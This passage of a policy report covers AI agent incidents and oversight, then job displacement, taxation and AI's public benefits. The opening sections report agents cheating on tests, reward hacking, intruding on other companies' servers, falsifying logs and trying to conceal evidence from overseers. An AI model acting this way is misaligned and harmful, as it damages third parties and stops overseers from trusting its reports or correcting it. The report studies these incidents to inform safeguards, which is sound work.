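The July incidents fit the planning assumption in one respect, because the agents' aim was much the same as in earlier test cheating. In METR's June test, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for hidden answers inside the test environment. A month later, OpenAI's agents looked for clues on another company's servers. OpenAI also found a link between the two in its records of one training run, during which the model searched more and more often for hidden files and probed the limits of its tools. The training process rewarded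 some of this behavior, which may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the hacking test.

More capable agents could do more damage in pursuit of the same aim. They also shared discoveries, which let them achieve things none could have done alone. In the formula for yearly harm, greater capability and sharing both raise the severity of a failure, even if failures become no more common.

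The conditions were unusual, however. All three organisations had switched off or left out safeguards that are in the versions ordinary customers use. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test by a factor of more than 100. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions implied that the agent could not solve the task by permitted means. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

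Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. OpenAI drew a different conclusion about its own case, which CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* describes as a failure of alignment as much as of security. The different conclusions are partly justified because Anthropic had wrongly told its models that nothing they could reach was real. This error does not fully excuse the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.7, which identified the target as real in all four of its runs and continued.

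It is not very reassuring that people had set up some of the tests wrongly, because OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have some of the world's most experienced testers of AI agents. A town council that connects an agent to its payment system will probably make more mistakes with permissions than those testers did.

A better reason for optimism is that more capable models may follow instructions more closely. *SpecBench* (2026) compares how coding agents perform on visible and hidden tests. Strong and weak models did almost equally well on the visible tests, but the weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones, which suggests that they had written code to pass the visible tests without building what the task required. The gap between visible and hidden test results shrank as general ability rose, but remained even for the strongest models. In Anthropic's incidents, too, only the newest of the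 three models stopped by itself after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that, of five models playing text-based games, most cheated more as the games became harder. Instructions to obey the rules reduced cheating but did not end it. Models that kept a memory of earlier games tended to keep cheating once they had started.

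A new model can cheat less than its predecessor on every kind of task and still cheat more overall, because people give better models harder work. In a hypothetical example, an old model cheats on 1% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and a new model cheats half as often on each. If hard tasks rise from 10% to 50% of the workload, the overall cheating rate rises from 1.9% to 2.75%.

Developers may also get better at training such behaviour away, partly by using AI to do the research. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes an August 2026 study in which Claude tried to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each one, Claude searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model and tested the result, then tried again.

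They measured success by how much a method closed the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. For example, a method that raised a model's score from 60 to 94 out of 100 would close 85% of the gap. Claude reduced all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, and its best methods also worked on tests it had not seen. Anthropic reports that on deception, Claude closed an average of 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for proposals from six experienced human researchers. The comparison favours Claude because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas.

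The study also included a test of the method on a much more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, close to the 72% closed by the version that Anthropic released.

This is encouraging for failures that researchers already know how to measure, but less so for rare or new ones, such as hundreds of agents organising an attack together, which may have no benchmark. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks, and OpenAI saw cheating increase during training. A monitoring model also found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the automated researchers' work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that the mistakes left in such research will tend to be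 the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch, so a safety assessment could be convincing but wrong.

A fall in visible misbehaviour could reflect better concealment rather than better behaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried that they had learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already told METR that the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR thinks outsiders would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell real improvement from concealment.

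Governments should therefore plan for incidents that do more damage, but they should not assume that agents will misbehave more often per task, because the evidence on frequency is mixed and most of it comes from tests. In the meantime, governments can limit how much harm any one agent could cause.

### What a government needs to know about an agent

A benefits office that wanted to use an agent to update claimants' records would need to know what the agent has permission to do, who operates it, what its logs record and who can stop it.

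The office should test the agent's permissions, because Anthropic and Irregular were both wrong about what the models could reach. Before the agent starts work, a staff member could use its account to try to open an outside website or change a payment. AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and the office could apply the same rule to any power to alter records. The office should also specify whose instructions the agent may follow, because otherwise the agent might accept another agent's message as authorisation, as happened at OpenAI.

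The operator is the organisation answerable for what the agent does. It can be unclear which organisation that is when a ministry buys an agent from a supplier that uses another company's model. The contract should name one organisation that must answer for mistakes, and outsiders should be able to find out which it is. Anthropic notified two victims three days after it identified the incidents, but was still trying to reach the third when it published its account. A public register of contacts for government agents would make it easier for people to report problems to the operator. It would not help if an agent used false identities, so the operator must also keep its own record of where each agent is running.

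Logs are useful only if the agent cannot change them. In the Hugging Face case, METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated. The benefits office should therefore have a separate system log each action and store the logs where the agent cannot access them. According to The Decoder, METR thinks an investigation should establish, among other things, which model was involved, which safeguards were active and how the agent's reasoning developed. The office could not establish any of this from the finished claimant records alone.

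Someone also has to monitor the agent's logs while it works. OpenAI had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it during this test. The company says the current version of the software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Finally, the office must name someone with the authority to stop the agent, including at night and at weekends. When OpenAI's staff receive a severe alert, they should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of its alert. The decision would be harder for a benefits office, where stopping the agent could delay payments. Staff will be slow to stop it unless they have rehearsed paying claimants without it.

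## Jobs, incomes and the concentration of gains

AI can also hurt people when it works as intended. A firm whose AI agents handle customer complaints well may stop hiring people for that work. In the United States, the clearest sign of this so far may be a shortage of entry-level jobs in some office occupations, though economists dispute how much of it AI caused. Labour ministries will probably have to prepare for a larger effect before economists settle that question.

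### Fewer first jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence, using records from ADP, an American payroll company. Its sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, at the same firms, up to June 2026. The paper ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how far language models could do or speed up their tasks. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%.

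Most of the 19% gap arose because firms hired fewer young people, not because young workers lost their jobs. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that remote work explains the fall in the junior share of new hires better than AI does. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in four English-speaking countries between 2017 and 2025. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home, so researchers who study only one influence can attribute the other's effect to it. On its own, high exposure to either predicts a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share. When Lambert and Schindler estimate the two together, the effect of remote work remains and most of the AI effect disappears. Beginners are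 harder to supervise and teach at a distance, which gives firms a reason to prefer experienced staff.

Other research also suggests that AI may not be to blame for young people's difficulty finding work. Allwork.Space's *Remote Work May Be To Blame For Gen Z's Entry-Level Hiring Crisis* (2026) reports that the New York Fed linked jobs that people can do remotely to as much as 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found no consistent harm in AI-exposed occupations. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), David Deming of Harvard points out that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out.

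The timing is good evidence that something other than AI started the decline, but weaker evidence about what has kept it going. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found persists when they control for remote work, and it widened in 2026, after Lambert and Schindler's data end. But it shrinks when they control for education, and it is smaller in national surveys, so they do not claim that AI caused it. The remote-work and AI explanations may be connected. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, an essay in Deming's newsletter Forked Lightning, suggests that remote work broke junior jobs into routine digital tasks, which AI could then take over. Planners can reasonably assume that AI accounts for part of the gap, but nobody has established how much.

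The evidence on graduate unemployment is less dramatic. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites studies, including one by Fairlie and Wu, that found no distinct fall in junior hiring or rise in unemployment since language models spread. OPB puts unemployment at 5.7% for recent graduates and 4.1% for all workers. Unemployment has also risen over the past three years among young people without degrees, who are less exposed to AI, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*. A shortage of jobs in exposed occupations need not raise unemployment if graduates find other work, though that work may be worse. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) puts the underemployment rate for recent American graduates, the share in jobs that do not normally require a degree, at 42%.

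Most firms have yet to adopt AI. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* notes that only 3.7% of firms in the US Census Bureau's business survey were using it in September 2023, which makes AI an unlikely cause of hiring problems that began in 2022. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok, both writing in August 2026, cite later Census figures that show a rise from 18% to 22% in eight months. The 2023 question may have been narrower, so the later figures are a safer guide to the trend. At that rate, half a percentage point a month, adoption would take more than four and a half years to reach half of firms.

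The latest national figures do not show mass displacement either. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). But unemployment fell to 4.0%, partly because people left the workforce. AI is also creating work for now. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November as unemployment rate falls* reports record spending on data-centre construction and 95,000 new construction jobs in 2026 up to October, though many of these jobs will presumably end once the projects are finished.

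### When displaced workers have nowhere to go

American employers lay off about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, and most of them find other work. If AI took over only customer service, many of the people affected could move into bookkeeping or office administration. If it took over all three at once, workers from all three fields would compete for the remaining jobs and push down wages in those jobs. Families with less income would also spend less, so restaurants and shops could lay off workers whose jobs AI had not taken over.

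*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates job displacement by AI in a small labour market that starts with 250 jobs. AI systems apply for the same openings as people, at 70% of the human wage. Unemployment is 8.3 percentage points higher in the period when AI arrives. The increase shrinks to 2.9 points by the middle of the run, as firms expand and rehire, but ends at 4.5. Although 94% of dismissed workers eventually find another job, they keep competing with AI applicants, which apply several times as often.

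Banning dismissals would not prevent all the job losses. In the simulation, AI reduces employment by 12.2 people without a ban and by 5.0 with one. Losses remain under the ban because firms can still give new openings to AI. The simulation is too small to predict national unemployment, but its result fits the American evidence that firms have so far adjusted mainly by hiring less.

Two of the British scenarios show how much depends on firms' choices. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both score 3 out of 5 for AI capability, but Augmented Growth scores 2 for labour displacement and Transformation Economy scores 4. In Augmented Growth, laws, social expectations and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and most firms use AI to produce more. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate jobs that people can do remotely, and only half of the workers replaced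 find new work. Consumer spending then weakens, which cancels almost all the growth expected from AI.

The Government Office for Science also gives Open Frontier, where AI progress has slowed, a displacement score of 3, higher than in Augmented Growth, where AI is much more capable. A labour ministry therefore cannot infer job losses from a capability forecast alone. It also needs to know whether firms that adopt AI are producing more with the same staff or the same amount with fewer.

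### Deciding later and building now

Sarma and colleagues advise waiting for observed effects before changing labour policy, which is sensible because a benefit for mass unemployment is expensive and may never be needed. But a ministry that decides to pay people can do so within a week only if it already has a system to find them, check their claims and send the money.

Benefit systems take years to build. Britain legislated for Universal Credit, its main working-age benefit, in 2012, planned to finish moving claimants onto it by 2017, and was still moving them in 2025. In the United States, Congress added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits in 2020, partly because many state computer systems could not calculate a supplement based on each person's lost wages. The Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraudsters took $100 billion to $135 billion in pandemic unemployment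 benefits.

A government can avoid much of this by setting up a larger benefit before deciding whether to pay it. Parliament could approve the benefit without starting payments, while the benefits agency tests the payment software with a few thousand volunteers. If mass job displacement never comes, the government will have spent money only on the software and the tests.

The same problem came up at a workshop in Washington on 29 and 30 July 2026. The organisers were Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, unions and civil society groups, and the Windfall Trust, which works on the economics of AI. They asked 46 people which measures would be worth starting in 2026 under either of two futures for 2030, which Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* defines. In "Slow", AI progress slows, and insecure work and underemployment spread without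 a striking rise in unemployment. In "Fast", progress speeds up, robotics advances, and jobs disappear faster than new ones appear.

Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* reports that participants on the American track gave more support to five kinds of measure: taxes on AI wealth, wider collective bargaining, public services that do not depend on having a job, broader and more generous unemployment insurance, and much more training through community colleges and apprenticeships. They wanted to expand existing programmes, such as Medicare and Social Security, in case the Fast future left no time to create new ones. Many doubted that these measures would be enough for the Fast future. The voters were a small invited group, about a third of them from industry, and they worked from the organisers' starter list.

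### One year of job losses

*What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that 6.9 million Americans were unemployed in November, a rate of 4.0%. This implies a labour force of about 172.5 million, of whom 165.6 million have jobs. The table shows what would happen if 1%, 3% or 10% of those with jobs lost them to AI within a year, on top of ordinary layoffs.

It assumes that everyone affected receives $500 a week, a round figure close to the recent American average. Half find work after 14 weeks, and half use up the 26 weeks that most states allow, so the average claim lasts 20 weeks and costs $10,000. The job losses are spread evenly over the year.

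| Share of workers losing jobs | People affected | Extra people on benefits at a time | Extra cost | Unemployment rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7 million | 0.6 million | $17 billion | 4.5% |
| 3% | 5.0 million | 1.9 million | $50 billion | 5.4% |
| 10% | 16.6 million | 6.4 million | $166 billion | 8.8% |

In a typical week in 2025, American states paid regular unemployment benefits to about 1.9 million people. The 1% case would add a third to that number, the 3% case would double it, and the 10% case would more than quadruple it. State agencies could probably manage the 1% case with overtime and the 3% case with difficulty, but the 10% case would need systems that many states do not yet have.

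The speed of job losses matters as much as the total. If the 3% lost their jobs within three months, all 5 million would be on benefits at once, instead of 1.9 million.

The table probably overstates the cost and understates the hardship, because many unemployed people receive no benefits. In November 2025, 7.8 million people were unemployed, about four times the number on regular benefits. If a quarter of the people in the 3% case received payments, the cost would fall to about $12 billion and 3.7 million people would receive nothing. The true share would probably be higher than a quarter, since laid-off workers qualify more often than people looking for a first job.

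### Support for people who lose work

Expanding unemployment insurance automatically is the most promising first step, because the agencies, records and payment methods already exist. The United States has a limited version, which adds 13 or 20 weeks of benefits when a state's unemployment passes a set level and is clearly higher than in recent years. If AI keeps unemployment high for a long time, the extra weeks can stop because unemployment is no longer higher than in recent years. Long-term unemployment is also a problem in good times. ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* reports that 1.9 million Americans had been out of work for at least 27 weeks, longer than regular benefits last in most states.

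Unemployment insurance would also miss many of the people AI may be affecting now. A graduate who cannot find a first job has usually not worked enough to qualify. A government that wants to help such graduates needs a separate allowance for new jobseekers, or a subsidy for firms that hire and train them.

Wage insurance helps people who find a new job at lower pay. Someone whose wage falls from $1,000 to $700 a week might receive half the difference, $150 a week, for two years. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) studied an American scheme for workers aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. Eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in the long run, and the scheme probably paid for itself. Wage insurance would do less in the Fast future, where there may be few jobs to return to. The United States would also have to rebuild the system for delivering it, because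 Congress let the larger programme that contained the scheme lapse in 2022.

Retraining is popular, but it has had mixed results in trials. In a large randomised trial of America's main federal employment programme (Fortson and colleagues, 2017), personal help from advisers raised earnings, but adding money for training brought no clear further gain within 30 months. Programmes that screen applicants and train them for particular occupations with local vacancies have done better. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2022) reviewed trials of such programmes and found earnings gains of 14% to 39% in the year after training.

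Governments should therefore copy the design of the successful schemes before expanding training on a large scale. Even then, AI might become able to do the new job before the trainee finishes the course. American participants at the workshop mostly favoured training in both futures, while those on the global track more often thought it suited the Slow future. The global track's view seems better supported, because training cannot create vacancies.

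Layoff reporting costs little, but the reports can mislead. Employers attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, nearly double the total for all of 2025 and about 1% of ordinary layoffs over six months. Partnership on AI notes that some employers may be blaming AI for layoffs caused by earlier overhiring, which critics call "AI-washing". Others may avoid mentioning AI. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would also require large companies to report positions left unfilled because of AI, but the reports would still depend on employers' accounts of their own motives.

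Payroll records are more reliable because they show what employers did. Governments that already collect monthly payroll returns could add an occupation code and publish employment by age and occupation. They could then repeat the Stanford analysis across nearly all firms rather than just one company's clients, but the results would not settle whether AI had caused a change.

### Taxes and public stakes

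If AI replaces workers, governments can lose tax revenue even as firms become more profitable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a British firm replaces an employee who costs £50,000 a year with an AI service that costs £20,000. The state loses £15,000 in taxes on the employee's pay. The firm's profit rises by £30,000, and at the British rate of 25% it pays £7,500 more in corporation tax. The state is £7,500 worse off before it pays the former employee any benefits.

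Taxing capital more heavily could close this gap. The American participants supported using capital gains and corporate taxes but did not agree on one mechanism. Governments usually collect capital gains tax only when an owner sells, so wealth can grow untaxed for years. Corporate tax raises little from a company spending most of its income on data centres. A windfall tax applies only to profits above a normal return, so it should discourage investment less than a general tax increase. But officials would have to define a normal return for companies that lost money for years.

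Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* summarises a sequence Anthropic has proposed for these measures. Governments would introduce wage insurance and investment accounts for citizens now, expand unemployment insurance if joblessness reached recession levels, and leave new tax bases and regular cash payments for unprecedented unemployment. This order makes sense for spending but is riskier for taxes, which take time to design and would be needed just as income tax receipts were falling. Governments could draft the new taxes early and leave the rates at zero. They should examine the tax part of the proposal carefully, because Anthropic would probably pay some of those taxes itself.

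Public stakes in AI companies would let citizens share in the profits as owners. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports that OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American a stake in AI companies, and that Alex Bores, a congressional candidate, has proposed an AI dividend as insurance for people who lose their jobs. A stake would pay most if AI companies became extremely profitable, which could be when displaced workers need the money.

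The payouts would be modest unless the stake were very large. In a hypothetical example, a fund that owned 10% of AI companies worth $10 trillion and paid out 4% a year would distribute $40 billion, or about $230 for each person in the American labour force. That could supplement unemployment benefits but not replace wages. Some participants at the workshop opposed government ownership of leading AI companies. One reasonable objection is that a government that profits from a company may regulate it less strictly. An independent fund that had no say in managing the companies would reduce this conflict of interest but not eliminate it.

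### Market concentration and gains that flow abroad

Whether the profits are large enough to tax depends partly on competition. In the Transformation Economy scenario, two American companies hold nearly the whole market for leading models, and open-weight models trail them by about 18 months. In 2026 the lag was around four months, far shorter than in the scenario. If it grew to eight months and then twelve, that would be an early sign that the market was moving towards the scenario.

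The Government Office for Science expects frontier development to remain highly concentrated in general, while cheaper models handle more and more ordinary work. If a law firm can do most of its work with a free model, the frontier companies cannot charge it much for the same service. Competition authorities should therefore count the companies that make frontier models and also study how much valuable work requires one. Government buyers can help by insisting on contracts that let them switch suppliers.

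More competition also brings security risks. In Open Frontier, many developers compete, prices stay low and countries depend less on the United States, but criminals also use the widely available models, and attacks generally outpace defences. Supporting open-weight models is therefore an economic policy that also affects security, and the ministries responsible for each should decide on it together.

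For most countries, the greater concern is that AI profits are earned abroad. In Transformation Economy, British firms pay American companies for models and increasingly use data centres in continental Europe, because energy prices and planning rules hold back construction in the UK. Profits from financial and professional services flow abroad, while income tax receipts fall and welfare spending rises. The UK also has little leverage in trade negotiations, partly because it depends on the technology.

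Such a country can tax sales when it cannot tax profits. Since 2020 the UK has charged 2% on the British revenues of large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces, and it could extend the tax to AI services. But suppliers might pass the cost on to British customers, and the American government could respond with tariffs. Suppliers would also owe the tax whether or not they made a profit.

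Poorer countries have fewer options. A country that exports call-centre work could lose those jobs and have no AI profits to tax. Participants on the workshop's global track favoured open-source models trained on local data and in local languages, worker protections in public contracts, a voice for workers in decisions about AI, and shared data on its effects on jobs. For the Fast future, they leaned towards public investment and social protection. They were wary of paying for these with loans, since many of these countries already have heavy debts.

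Countries with savings could instead buy shares in foreign AI companies through a public fund or state pension scheme. The shares would return some of the profits that leave the country, and buying them does not require American agreement to a new tax. Timing is the main risk. In Slow Burn, AI share prices fall sharply in 2028, so a government that had invested heavily the year before would lose money on shares it bought as insurance against a future that had not arrived. Small, regular purchases over several years would limit that loss.

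## Turning faster AI progress into public benefit

Governments can tax or share AI's gains only if those gains exist, and so far they have been much smaller than the improvement in the models. Planning for a benefit is much like planning for a harm. Officials need to find out what is holding the benefit back and how long it would take to remove that obstacle.

### Much more code, slightly more software

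AI is further ahead in software than in almost any other field, so the gap between what AI can do and the benefit people get from it is easiest to measure there. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, and matched those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Developers who used every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, recorded 180% more changes to their code. But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the finished versions that other people can install.

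People still have to review the code and decide what to publish. Demirer and colleagues estimate that extra code is a very poor substitute for this human work, so most of it waits for review or goes unused. Four large app marketplaces gained new apps, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release did not rise. The apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

Marketplaces also don't include the software that firms write for themselves. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey for the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it with coding agents. The share of large firms using agents beyond the pilot stage rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Yet the share of all respondents who credited AI with any effect on operating profit stayed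 at 37%, even though 80% said it made them personally more productive.

Competition can pass savings on to customers as lower prices, so AI may still be producing benefits where profits are flat. The survey answers are also self-reported. The 6% of respondents whose firms gained most were more likely to have redesigned their work around AI instead of adding it to existing routines. This fits the software evidence, but well-managed firms may be better both at redesigning work and at gaining from AI. McKinsey also sells advice on such redesigns.

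### The slowest step

Suppose a process takes 100 days, and AI makes 60 days' worth of the work ten times faster. That work now takes 6 days, but the other 40 days remain, so the whole process takes 46 days and is about 2.2 times faster. If officials then halve the remaining 40 days, the total falls to 26 days and the process is about 3.8 times faster than at the start. In general:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of time unchanged + share accelerated ÷ speed-up of that share)

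The unchanged 40 days limit the gain however fast the AI becomes. A government that already uses AI for the easy part will therefore often gain more from improving the slow part than from buying a better model.

Drug development is a real example. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, estimated that companies took an average of 31.2 months from first making a compound to testing it in people. Clinical trials took another 80.8 months, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took 16.0 months to approve the drug. The table applies invented speed-ups to those averages.

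| Change | Total time | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 years | 1 |
| AI makes the work before trials ten times faster | 8.3 years | 1.3 |
| The same, and the FDA halves its review | 7.7 years | 1.4 |
| The same AI speed-up, and trials take half as long | 5.0 years | 2.2 |
| All three | 4.3 years | 2.5 |

Trials take up most of the time needed to develop a new drug. Politicians who want faster cures often start with the regulator, but its average review took only an eighth of the total. The FDA's current review targets are shorter than that average, at about 12 months from submission for a standard new drug and 8 for a priority one.

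The table leaves out drugs that fail in trials, and reducing those failures may matter more than speeding trials up. DiMasi and colleagues estimated that only about 12% of drugs that enter trials reach the market. If AI doubled that share by picking better candidates, twice as many drugs would reach the market from the same number entering trials, even if trials took as long as they do now.

Speeding up the early steps of a process can also slow down the later ones. Suppose a planning office can decide 100 applications a week. If developers using AI start sending 130 a week instead of 90, the backlog grows by 30 a week. Objectors can use AI too, so officials may have more letters to read for each application.

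### Mathematics waiting for readers

Mathematics needs no trials or factories, so once an AI produces a result, almost all the remaining work is checking and understanding it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems and that most results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each.

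Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

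OpenAI had been more careful with an earlier, smaller batch. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, it said that it had helped to formalise the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness. It called the October manuscripts raw research data, so a science ministry that counted all 722 as discoveries would include a good deal of unfinished work.

Checking can be fast when the tools exist. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Mathematicians can now rely on the result, but nobody has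 read the whole argument, so they cannot yet learn much from the method.

Computer checks also leave room for confusion. A Cambridge-led team found that the Lean code for OpenAI's September result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluids, did not match the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the team's leader still thinks the code contains a valid solution. OpenAI's model took 88 hours to find its solution and 17 to formalise it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for solving the problem, considers a solution only once it has been in print for two years. Finding the solution instantly would therefore shorten the route to the prize by less than 1%, though other researchers can use the result before then.

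Most fields have nothing like Lean, so the queue for human and physical checks will probably be longer there.

### Measured results in public services

Breast screening in Sweden is one of the best-measured uses of AI in a public service. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored the scans for risk, and one radiologist read most of them while two read the riskiest. Radiologists in this group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with no significant increase in false alarms. In January 2026 the researchers reported that 12% fewer cancers had appeared between screenings in the AI group, which was enough to show that AI screening was no worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

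The software was a specialised image reader, not a frontier model, and the conditions were favourable. The scans were already digital, doctors could eventually establish who had cancer, and the clinics no longer had two radiologists read every scan. Without that last change, the software would have saved no reading time.

Results from office work are less clear. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. In a separate Copilot trial at the Department for Business and Trade, staff wrote some documents faster but did worse at analysing spreadsheets, and the department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made it more productive. Newer models are much better at such tasks, so the trials are weak evidence of what AI can do for an office now. But they show why officials should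 measure finished work as well as ask staff how much time they saved.

Xavier (2026) argues in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that public bodies benefit from AI only when they also change their routines, data and lines of responsibility. He has not tested his framework, but the Swedish trial supports the general point. A benefits office could apply it by recording how long a claim spends at each stage. If a disability claim spends six weeks waiting for a doctor's report, software that drafts the decision letter in a minute will barely shorten the claimant's wait.

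### What governments can speed up

Regulators can shorten reviews by hiring more reviewers or by setting tighter deadlines, which can affect safety differently. Since 1992 the FDA has charged drug companies fees, used the money to hire staff, and accepted deadlines in return. Reviews became much faster. But Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed their data. A deadline is safer if the regulator first has enough people to meet it. AI could check that applications are complete, which would leave reviewers more time for judgement.

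Trial capacity deserves more money than faster review, judging by the durations above. Some follow-up cannot be shortened, such as the five years needed to measure five-year survival, but recruiting patients and agreeing contracts with hospitals can go faster. In 2020 Britain's RECOVERY trial enrolled Covid patients through ordinary public hospitals and showed in about 100 days that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Ordinary research lacks the patients and goodwill that a pandemic brings, but a health service could keep such a network's contracts, staff and shared records ready for other diseases. Laboratory capacity takes longer to expand because it requires buildings and trained technicians.

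Usable public data can have large and unexpected benefits. Scientists have deposited protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive, since 1971. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on about 170,000 of these structures, then released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Nobody had planned the archive for AI, but it was useful because researchers had spent decades recording results in a common format. Governments can start preparing health, transport or land records now, but they need strict privacy rules, because a leak of medical records could end public support for sharing them.

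Getting staff who can buy and test AI is probably the cheapest and fastest improvement a government can make. The business department had people who could design a test, so it learned that its spreadsheet results were poor. A small council may have no such people, but a central team could run these tests once and publish the results for every council, as long as each council still checks the product on its own cases.

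Electricity has the longest lead time. The International Energy Agency (2025), in *Energy and AI*, estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected about 945 by 2030. A developer can build a data centre in two to three years, but a new transmission line in a rich country takes four to eight, so governments that wait to see whether demand arrives will then wait several more years for the line. But if a line is built for a data centre that never opens, other customers pay for it, so governments should ask developers for a deposit or a long-term commitment to pay. They can also remove speculative projects from the queue for grid connections. Britain has begun to do this by giving connections to projects that are ready and needed, rather than in order of application.

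More power does not guarantee more public benefit, though. Tinkoff and colleagues found that operating costs limited AI use at about one organisation in five, so cheaper computing would help some users, but it would do little for the software teams in the GitHub study, which were short of reviewers.

Access for smaller firms is already a problem. In the McKinsey survey, the share of smaller organisations using agents beyond the pilot stage stayed at 22%, while it rose among large firms. Differences between countries may be easier to close, at least among programmers. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, a modest and shrinking lead over other countries, but its sample covers people who already have a computer, an internet connection and programming skills.

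Two studies from Kenya suggest that people need support as well as access to benefit from AI. Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners an AI adviser and found no average effect on performance. Owners who were already doing well gained, while struggling owners did worse, perhaps because they asked about harder problems. In the other study, OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics, tested an assistant that warned clinicians about possible mistakes during nearly 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Penda had coached its staff to act on the warnings, and a government would need to copy that coaching along with the software. OpenAI has an interest in the result, and the study did not show that patients recovered better.

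### The costs of waiting and of haste

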